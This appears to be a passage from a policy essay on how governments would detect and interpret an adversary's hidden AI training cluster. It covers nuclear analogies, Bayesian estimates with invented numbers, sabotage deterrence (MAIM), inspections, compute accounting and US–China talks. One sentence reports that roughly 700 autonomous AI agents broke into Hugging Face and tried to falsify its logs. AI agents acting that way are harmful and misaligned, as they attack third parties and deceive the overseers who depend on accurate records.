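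A search can also start with the people involved, because they know the project's purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies looking for covert projects should first identify the individuals and organizations likely to do the restricted work. Analysts who find a building by following a known military research team already have some evidence of its purpose, whereas analysts who find one by scanning images for fans have almost none.

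Inspectors who got inside could count the chips and read their model numbers, but they still might not learn what the chips had been doing. American visitors to Kumchang-ri settled the question by finding empty tunnels, whereas finding a hall full of working chips would confirm only that the chips were there. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues think the technical methods for checking such records confidentially are not yet ready.

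### How a cluster differs from an enrichment plant

Governments have decades of practice at interpreting secret nuclear sites, but a hidden AI cluster would reveal less about its owner's purpose than a secret enrichment plant does. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors use, or to the roughly 90 percent that suits weapons. Observers can narrow down which the owner wants by checking whether the country has reactors that need the fuel. An AI cluster can translate documents, recommend videos, design drugs, or train a model that helps attack computer networks, and its operators can switch between these tasks by loading different software.

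Operators of an enrichment plant can also change what they make, but the uranium is evidence of what they did. Inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment, and swab surfaces for particles. Chips leave no comparable physical evidence, so unless someone has kept trustworthy records, an inspector who arrives after a training run has finished may find the same machines running a model for customers.

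A dangerous quantity is also better defined for uranium than for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. An analyst who thinks a plant could produce 50 kilograms a year can estimate that it would make enough for a bomb about every six months. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the kilogram is the number of calculations used to train a model, and there is no agreed number that makes a model dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals for strict international limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.

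The Huawei site shows how much this matters. Epoch AI puts its current capacity at 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. If the operators could use 40 percent of that for one training run, which is an assumption for illustration, the times would be:

| Proposed limit (calculations) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 6 months |

Even an analyst who knew exactly how many chips the site had might not know whether to call the danger immediate or distant. The table also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. The building may also be only part of a project, since developers can combine several. Google trained its largest early Gemini model across multiple data centers.

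Even a correct answer would give only the time needed to finish a training run. Developers may not know what a model can do until they test it, and a model that is good at finding software flaws also helps defenders. With uranium, by contrast, the remaining steps to a weapon are difficult but fairly well understood.

The most important difference may be legal. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material and where it is. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the original inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and the strongest version has had no known major failure. Under such rules, failing to declare a plant can be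 a violation whatever its purpose, so observers learn something from discovering it even before they know what is inside.

No treaty obliges states to declare AI clusters, so a government that doesn't disclose one has not broken a promise. Baker thinks states might agree to declare them, since nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. If they did, the same photograph of an undeclared cluster would be much stronger evidence about a state's intentions. Similarly, the only Soviet radar that caused a crisis was the one built in a forbidden place.

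### What the reported cases were hiding

When there is no declaration to compare a cluster with, "hidden" can refer to the building, the chips, their origin or the people using them. A building's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is hidden. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes Huawei's largest data center, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, as looking like a European town with a clock tower and a bridge. Journalists have photographed and named the site, even though its design could be taken for a disguise.

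In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips in 39 data centers, mostly in the Xinjiang region, although the United States had restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) explains that Bloomberg's evidence came from investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings. The companies had told Chinese authorities which chips they wanted. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 80,500 of the chips were meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County. The records covered the buildings and the plans, but not how anyone would obtain the chips.

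American officials estimated that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, and people familiar with the government's investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The Decoder's article on Bloomberg's reporting adds that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, regarded smuggling as an established fact, but that Bloomberg had found no direct evidence of centralized purchasing. Nvidia replied that asking for restricted chips online was not the same as building a working data center. The Xinjiang government did not respond. The filings were good evidence of demand for the chips, but they only weakly supported the existence of a cluster of that size.

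A second case, from November 2026, has better evidence, but of much less hardware. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carried a Bloomberg report that two companies had installed Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. One had offered a rack of them as security for a bank loan. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and matched it to a model that holds 72 Blackwell chips. The other company's loan documents described a server of the same generation. Local media had said that the site could house as many as 800,000 servers, but it was unclear what else the site contained or how the rack had reached China. The firmest evidence therefore covered one rack and one server, and the data center housing them had not been hidden.

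The site had ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under American investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* reports that Megaspeed had shown investors an image of the facility in 2024 without naming the country, and that nobody had confirmed that the company was directly involved in supplying the chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed that same week. Mint's *Banned Nvidia chips surface in China despite Trump’s ‘2–3 year’ wait remark* quotes the department's filing, which cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed was or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. That claim is about where chips go and doesn't cover what anyone in Shanghai was training.

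In another reported case, the cluster was lawful but its user was secret. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent was the main customer for about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese firm with a data center near Osaka. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of that report, says that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that a Tokyo company acted as intermediary. Datasection referred only to a "large customer" and said that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. Even daily satellite images of the building would not have revealed Tencent's involvement.

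In all three cases, journalists found the evidence, mostly in documents or from sources, and it concerned chips and customers. In the Al Kibar case, by contrast, one government showed another photographs from inside a rival's secret building. The three cases give some idea of what exposure may look like, but they don't show how often governments conceal whole clusters, or how many such clusters their intelligence agencies have already found.

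### Why would anyone hide one?

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. AI developers rent computing from large cloud firms, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at any particular data center is often secret. Competitors could learn a lot about a developer's plans from these arrangements. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a Chinese site has the computing power of 123,000 H100s, but says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

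Export controls give companies another reason to hide a cluster, one that is improper under American law but may still be commercial. A firm that wants faster chips for a chatbot has the same motive as a military laboratory to hide where the chips came from. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

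The owner may even be hiding chips from its own government. *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2025) cites an earlier Reuters report that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, and those less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips. That motive probably doesn't explain the Shanghai case, because a leasing firm owned by a local government agency financed some of the equipment there.

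Both peaceful and hostile states might hide an AI cluster because they fear attack. Baker expects owners of AI chips to worry that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs, and he notes that even a data center's location may be sensitive. Scher and Thiergart point out that some sites are secret because they run a government's classified networks. Such sites may contain no AI chips. A state that considers AI vital to its defense could hide a cluster to protect it from attack, just as it buries a command post.

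These other reasons limit how much the discovery should change a careful observer's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile state has a 50 percent chance of running a secret AI weapons project and a peaceful state never runs one. Suppose also that either kind of state has a 60 percent chance of containing a cluster hidden for another reason, and that searchers always find at least one hidden cluster if any exist. Searchers will then find a hidden cluster in 80 percent of hostile states and 60 percent of peaceful ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so an observer who initially saw a 30 percent chance that the state was hostile should raise that estimate only to 36 percent.

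Innocent explanations are rarer for a secret enrichment plant. If that 60 percent were 10 percent, searchers would find a plant in 55 percent of hostile states and 10 percent of peaceful ones, a ratio of 5.5. The same observer's estimate that the state is hostile should then rise to 70 percent.

Further evidence about the cluster could raise or lower the estimate. If a loan document showed that the owner had hidden it only to conceal smuggled chips for a commercial chatbot, the observer in this example should go back to 30 percent. A serial number showing only that the chips were smuggled wouldn't justify that, because a weapons project could use smuggled chips too.

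## How would leaders read the exposure of a hidden AI cluster?

No government seems to have publicly revealed a rival's secret AI cluster, though journalists have exposed chips and customers. Predictions about how leaders would react therefore have to be inferred from other evidence. War games or surveys of officials could help, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how officials would interpret such a discovery. The closest evidence is a remark in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Players commonly had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed both without stopping either. The essay acknowledges that the sample was small, and a player may sabotage a project without thinking its owner hostile. Other work on the subject is expert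 analysis, such as the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

### What each account predicts

Under the capabilities thesis, observers should react to how much the cluster adds to their estimate of the rival's computing power. Suppose analysts find a building with 40,000 H100s. The discovery raises their estimate by 2 percent if they thought the rival had 2 million, but doubles it if they thought the rival had 40,000. It may add nothing if sales records had already shown that the rival owned those chips. Secrecy itself shouldn't matter, because the same chips would be just as powerful in a declared data center.

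According to the behavior thesis, leaders would look at whether the owner had broken commitments and at what it had spent. Without a treaty on declaring AI clusters, most hidden ones would break no commitment. Spending on secrecy may not reveal the owner's intentions either, since leaving a sign off an ordinary building costs little, and even a peaceful government might pay to bury a cluster if it feared an attack.

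Under the selective attention thesis, agencies would attend to capacity and leaders to the photograph or a personal denial, as described earlier. The three theses imply different readings of the following hypothetical discoveries.

| Discovery | Capabilities thesis | Behavior thesis | Selective attention thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge cluster that nobody had asked about | Strong alarm | Little alarm | Agencies more alarmed than the leader |
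| A small cluster that the rival's leader had denied in person | Little alarm | Little alarm, since a denial is cheap talk | Leader more alarmed than the agencies |
| A small cluster that breaks a binding treaty | Little alarm | Strong alarm | Depends on what the leader thinks treaty-breaking reveals |

All three theses predict alarm at a huge cluster that broke a treaty and exposed a personal lie, so that reaction would not help anyone choose among them.

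Motivated skepticism predicts how leaders' reactions would differ, but not how alarmed the average leader would be. It predicts that a hawk would accept the discovery at face value but look for a trick if the rival then made a concession. A dove would look for an innocent explanation of the discovery but accept the concession.

### One discovery, three readers

The following scenario is an inference from these theories, and its numbers are invented. Two rival powers have agreed to limit the size of their training runs, and each lets the other's inspectors into the data centers it has declared. The agreement doesn't require them to declare every data center. Analysts in one country then find a converted factory in the other with enough cooling for about 40,000 H100s.

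A hawkish leader already thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival is hostile. He believes hostile states are four times as likely as peaceful ones to have an unlisted cluster, because a government with nothing to hide would have put it on its list. A dovish leader starts at 20 percent. She knows that companies in her own country keep data centers confidential, so she thinks hostile states are only 1.2 times as likely to have one. The intelligence agency starts at 40 percent and spends most of its report on how many chips the building could hold and how soon they could finish a forbidden training run. When the leaders press it for a view on intentions, it estimates that hostile states are 1.33 times as likely to have such a cluster.

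The rival then invites inspectors to spend a day at the factory. The dove thinks a hostile state would be one-fifth as likely as a peaceful one to do this. The hawk and the agency both say four-fifths as likely, because the operators could load harmless software before the inspectors arrived.

| Reader | Before | After the discovery | After the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish leader | 70% | 90% | 88% |
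| Dovish leader | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Intelligence agency | 40% | 47% | 42% |

The gap between the two leaders grows from 50 percentage points to 82. If both had used the agency's ratio for the discovery, they would have moved to 76 and 25 percent, leaving the gap almost unchanged. So the widening comes from what each leader believes about how hostile and peaceful states behave, and evidence could correct some of those beliefs. The hawk's ratio of 4 is too high if peaceful states often have undeclared clusters. The dove's ratio of 0.2 treats a one-day visit as stronger evidence of peaceful intentions than it is. If the inspectors could also read trustworthy records of what the chips had done, that ratio would be easier to defend, and using it would lower the agency's estimate to 15 percent.

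Vividness plays no role in this scenario. Even if the rival's leader had told the dove at a summit that no such site existed, motivated skepticism implies that she should still explain the factory away. But Carter and Chamberlain had each trusted a counterpart before they reacted so strongly to his conduct, and a hawk who expects lies would be less disappointed by one. If personal betrayal works for secret sites as it seems to have worked for invasions, the dove should change her mind more than the hawk. A ratio of 8, for example, would take her from 20 percent to 67. The two accounts therefore predict opposite reactions from a trusting leader who discovers a lie.

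### Would leaders be alarmed?

A hidden cluster has some advantages over other evidence in getting a leader's attention. Anyone can understand a photograph of a building and the statement that a rival concealed it. Restraint is much harder to picture, and a president could hear about it several times without forming an image of it. A state that stops a training run early, or leaves half its chips idle, produces nothing to photograph, and a limit on training is a number in a text, as the SALT II ceiling was.

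Recent incidents have also given leaders concrete examples of what AI systems can do. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to falsify its logs, and that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health portal. A briefer could start with these to explain why an unknown cluster was dangerous. The briefing's wording might matter too. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and "secret super intelligence site" is more frightening than "unlisted data center", though both could describe the same building.

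Fear of a sudden breakthrough might add to the alarm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a government with uncertain evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough. The government can wait for better information, or attack in the belief that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. If it thinks it has only weeks to act, it will find it harder to wait for a second analysis of a photograph.

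However, data centers are common, and a leader who hears about a new one has probably praised several at home. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the world regards AI training as normal and legitimate but missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. They also doubt that leaders would recognize a decisive AI advance with enough confidence to act on it. People who hear about a secret nuclear site can imagine a bomb, but they have no comparable picture of what a dangerous AI cluster produces. From above, the cluster looks like a data center that could be training a translation program.

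The most surprising AI news of early 2025 was the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. AI Frontiers notes that it shocked financial markets and surprised senior American officials. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, among other things. A leader who remembers R1 may conclude that the number of chips in a converted factory isn't the thing to worry about.

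The photograph on its own would probably cause less alarm, since a picture of fans on a roof means little until someone explains it. The explanation could cause alarm, especially if it included a broken promise or a previous lie. A leader's reaction would therefore depend a good deal on who briefed him first. It might also depend on what he wanted, because a president about to sign a trade agreement would have a reason to accept an innocent explanation.

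### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists want governments to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Under such a policy, a misread photograph could lead to an attack. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and missile strikes.

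MAIM seems to make it unnecessary to judge a rival's intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no state could rely on a rival's assurance that it would use superintelligence peacefully. They therefore expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of it as a threat to their existence. This resembles the version of the capabilities thesis in which observers assume the worst of any powerful state.

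Even so, a government would need to judge whether a particular cluster was part of a bid for dominance. Suppose a leader thinks sabotage would do his country 1 unit of harm, mostly through the risk of retaliation, and a rival's successful bid would do it 10. If sabotage always worked, he should order it whenever he thought the chance of such a bid was above 10 percent. But MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects more than stop them, and if it prevented only a fifth of the harm, he would need to be more than 50 percent sure. How a leader reads the photograph therefore matters a great deal under modest assumptions, but hardly at all if he expects enormous losses and has great faith in sabotage, because he will then act on very weak evidence.

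Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its AI projects against attack and ignores demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This treats hardening and secrecy as an index of hostility. But threatening sabotage can make that index much less reliable, because it gives peaceful states a reason to hide and harden their clusters too. Suppose that without such threats, 60 percent of hostile states and 20 percent of peaceful ones would do so, making hostile states three times as likely to do it. If threats raise those figures to 80 and 60 percent, hostile states are only 1.33 times as likely.

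Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the rival in their sequence has done more than hide a cluster. It has also refused to negotiate after several milder warnings, and fewer peaceful states would go that far. They also want governments to agree on transparency measures and to avoid hardening that might look like a drastic escalation. This answer is reasonable for a long confrontation, but it gives less guidance for the first days after a discovery, when the rival hasn't yet had a chance to refuse negotiations.

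The critics doubt that governments could get the evidence they would need. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would take months and be noticeable. MIRI answers that such research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that progress toward it will be gradual, so no single step would clearly cross the line. The line also depends on what the chips are doing, which photographs don't show. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections.

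AI Frontiers gives an example of a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this would be true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right that governments would spy on rival projects and consider attacking them anyway. But a declared policy of sabotage could make a false alarm more dangerous if the policy made a leader feel obliged to act.

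*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disrupt them. A rival whose hidden cluster is found learns that it can't count on hiding, which may discourage it from trying again. But the government that found the cluster learns that it had overlooked something, and it may start to worry about what else it has missed. That worry could make the standoff less stable even if the cluster turned out to be harmless.

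MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that governments could monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Under such limits, an undeclared cluster might be a violation whatever its purpose, as the radar at Krasnoyarsk was.

Others want to reduce the harm that misjudgments cause. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. A country that expects to withstand a rival's AI breakthrough has more time to find out what a hidden cluster is for, and by the arithmetic above, it would need more evidence before sabotage made sense.

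### Which costly signals exist in AI?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the theory of costly signals to AI, using Quek's four kinds of cost. One of its examples was the AI company Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released a similar product. The delay probably lost Anthropic business, but few outsiders could have noticed it at the time. A government that limits its own AI training has the same problem, because others can't give it credit for limits they don't see. Later proposals therefore focus on making restraint visible.

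Physical inspections are the simplest option. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centers and install security cameras to make sure that none were moved to a hidden site. The cameras wouldn't show what the chips were doing. A state that never meant to move its chips would lose little by accepting this restriction.

Another of their proposals comes close to the theoretical ideal of a costly signal. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, while a finished model can answer questions on a small group of chips. Engineers could therefore link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not the software.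 A peaceful state that also wanted to train large models would lose as much as a hostile one, so the signal works best for clusters whose owners say they only run finished models.

A state that wants to keep training AI could let inspectors check how it has used its chips. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center records what its chips have done, and inspectors check part of the record by rerunning the work elsewhere. The owner then tries to show that the unexplained hours of chip use are too few for a forbidden training run. But both sides would have to trust the computers that rerun the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest fitting existing equipment with devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use. These devices still need a lot of research.

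Companies already publish models for anyone to download, and because they can't take a model back, each release is a sunk cost. AI Frontiers observes that leading Chinese firms increasingly do this, and that it gives American intelligence some insight into their work. But a state with a stronger model in a hidden cluster could publish a weaker one just as easily, so the release reveals little about what else the state has.

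Wildeford and Delaney mention that states could even deliberately leave their AI projects open to attack. A state planning a bid for dominance would be reluctant to do this because it couldn't risk an interruption. But a peaceful state with an aggressive neighbor would also be reluctant, so a refusal would not be good evidence of hostile plans.

As with the inspections in the earlier example, a hostile state gives up less by sending any of these signals if it has other chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for hidden data centers as a separate task that an agreement needs alongside checks on declared ones.

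### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not announced any signal of this kind. In September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI safety incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, citing the Chinese account, reports that they also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

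Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the dialogue had been established. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks, that Trump rejected "globalist" regulation, and that the details of the incident channel were still to come. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. These reports don't make clear whether the dialogue's own November round took place.

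The most specific result is a statement of principle. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reports that both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is close to cheap talk as evidence of intentions, because a hostile government could make the same promise and nobody outside could check it. The principle also concerns the use of AI in military operations, so a secret training cluster wouldn't break it.

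The incident channel may not cover such a cluster either. Experts who spoke to VOA expected it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. An undeclared building is not an incident of this kind, although a government could use the channel to ask about one.

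In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States also tightened its chip controls, including for overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Tighter controls strengthen the commercial motive for secrecy, so the next hidden cluster that American analysts find in China, or abroad with a Chinese customer, may be slightly weaker evidence of hostile plans than it would have been before.

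Personal impressions could also matter. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. If a leader relies on such a relationship and his analysts then find a secret site, he might accept his counterpart's explanation, as Chamberlain accepted Hitler's assurances in 1938, or he might feel deceived, as Carter did over Afghanistan. He seems more likely to feel deceived if his counterpart had denied the site to his face. There is no public report of Xi or Trump making such a denial.

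### What an exposed state could do

A state with nothing to hide except a business secret should answer quickly and give details that the other government can check. The owner of a cluster could give the date of construction, the electricity supplier and the chip purchases. The Soviets similarly gave a date for the brigade, and the CIA could test it. If several of these details match what the discovering government knows privately, the explanation becomes more credible, because a liar would have to guess which facts the other side could check.

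The owner should also leave the machines and their records alone until inspectors arrive. Operators can move or delete a model much faster than the Soviets could remove a radar, so an invitation to inspect tomorrow is better evidence than one for next month. Demolition would be less reassuring than it was at Krasnoyarsk, because the owner could first truck away the chips, which are the valuable part of a cluster. Keeping the chips under cameras, with slow connections between them, would better show that the owner wasn't just moving the project. The owner could also let inspectors interview the staff, though Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie.

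The discovering government will then worry about a second site. To ease that worry, the exposed state would have to account for its other chips. Suppose records show that it acquired 200,000 chips, and inspectors find 150,000 in declared data centers and 40,000 in the exposed cluster. At most 10,000 of the recorded chips could then be in another hidden cluster. That limit is a far more useful assurance than a promise that no other cluster exists, although smuggled or domestically made chips missing from the records would weaken it.

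Threats of sabotage make a refusal to admit inspectors harder to interpret. In the first section's invented example, a peaceful government gained 5 from being believed and lost 2 by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors' findings would also help the other side plan an attack, that loss might rise to 6. The government would then turn inspectors away even with nothing hostile to hide, because it would lose more than it gained. The discovering government could reduce the loss by sending inspectors from a third country, or by accepting equipment that confirms compliance without revealing how the site works. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear rules allow others to presume a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate. That presumption is fair only if the state has agreed to inspections and can accept them without making itself much less safe.

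### What the discovering government could ask

Analysts should first establish whether the owner broke a rule or a promise, and whether the person who made the promise knew about the site. As with the brigade in Cuba, they should also find out how old the site is and whether the agencies' totals already include its chips.

The government could estimate how often innocent owners have sites like this by asking its analysts to search a friendly country with the same methods. If they find a dozen large data centers there that appear on no public list, one in the rival's territory is weak evidence of anything, but if they find none, the hawk in the scenario has a better argument. A search at home would be even easier, because the government could ask the owners what the buildings were for.

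Before contacting the rival, officials could write down which answers would make them think it more hostile and which would make them think it less so. Unlike Henderson's test of the naval agreement, their test should bear directly on what worries them, such as whether the owner allows an unannounced visit to the site within a week. If an official can't name any answer that would reassure him, his colleagues should know that before they rely on his reading of the reply.

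The government should also ask the rival privately first. Carter's public stand on the Soviet brigade in Cuba left neither side an easy way to back down. A private question lets the rival correct the record without humiliation. It also gives a hostile state time to move its work, so analysts should watch the site while they wait for a reply.

Finally, leaders could ask which of their decisions depend on what the rival intends. Protecting hospitals and power stations against AI-driven cyberattacks makes sense whether the cluster belongs to a military laboratory or a chatbot company. A government can start on that the day the cluster is exposed, and hold off on sabotage or sanctions until it knows more.
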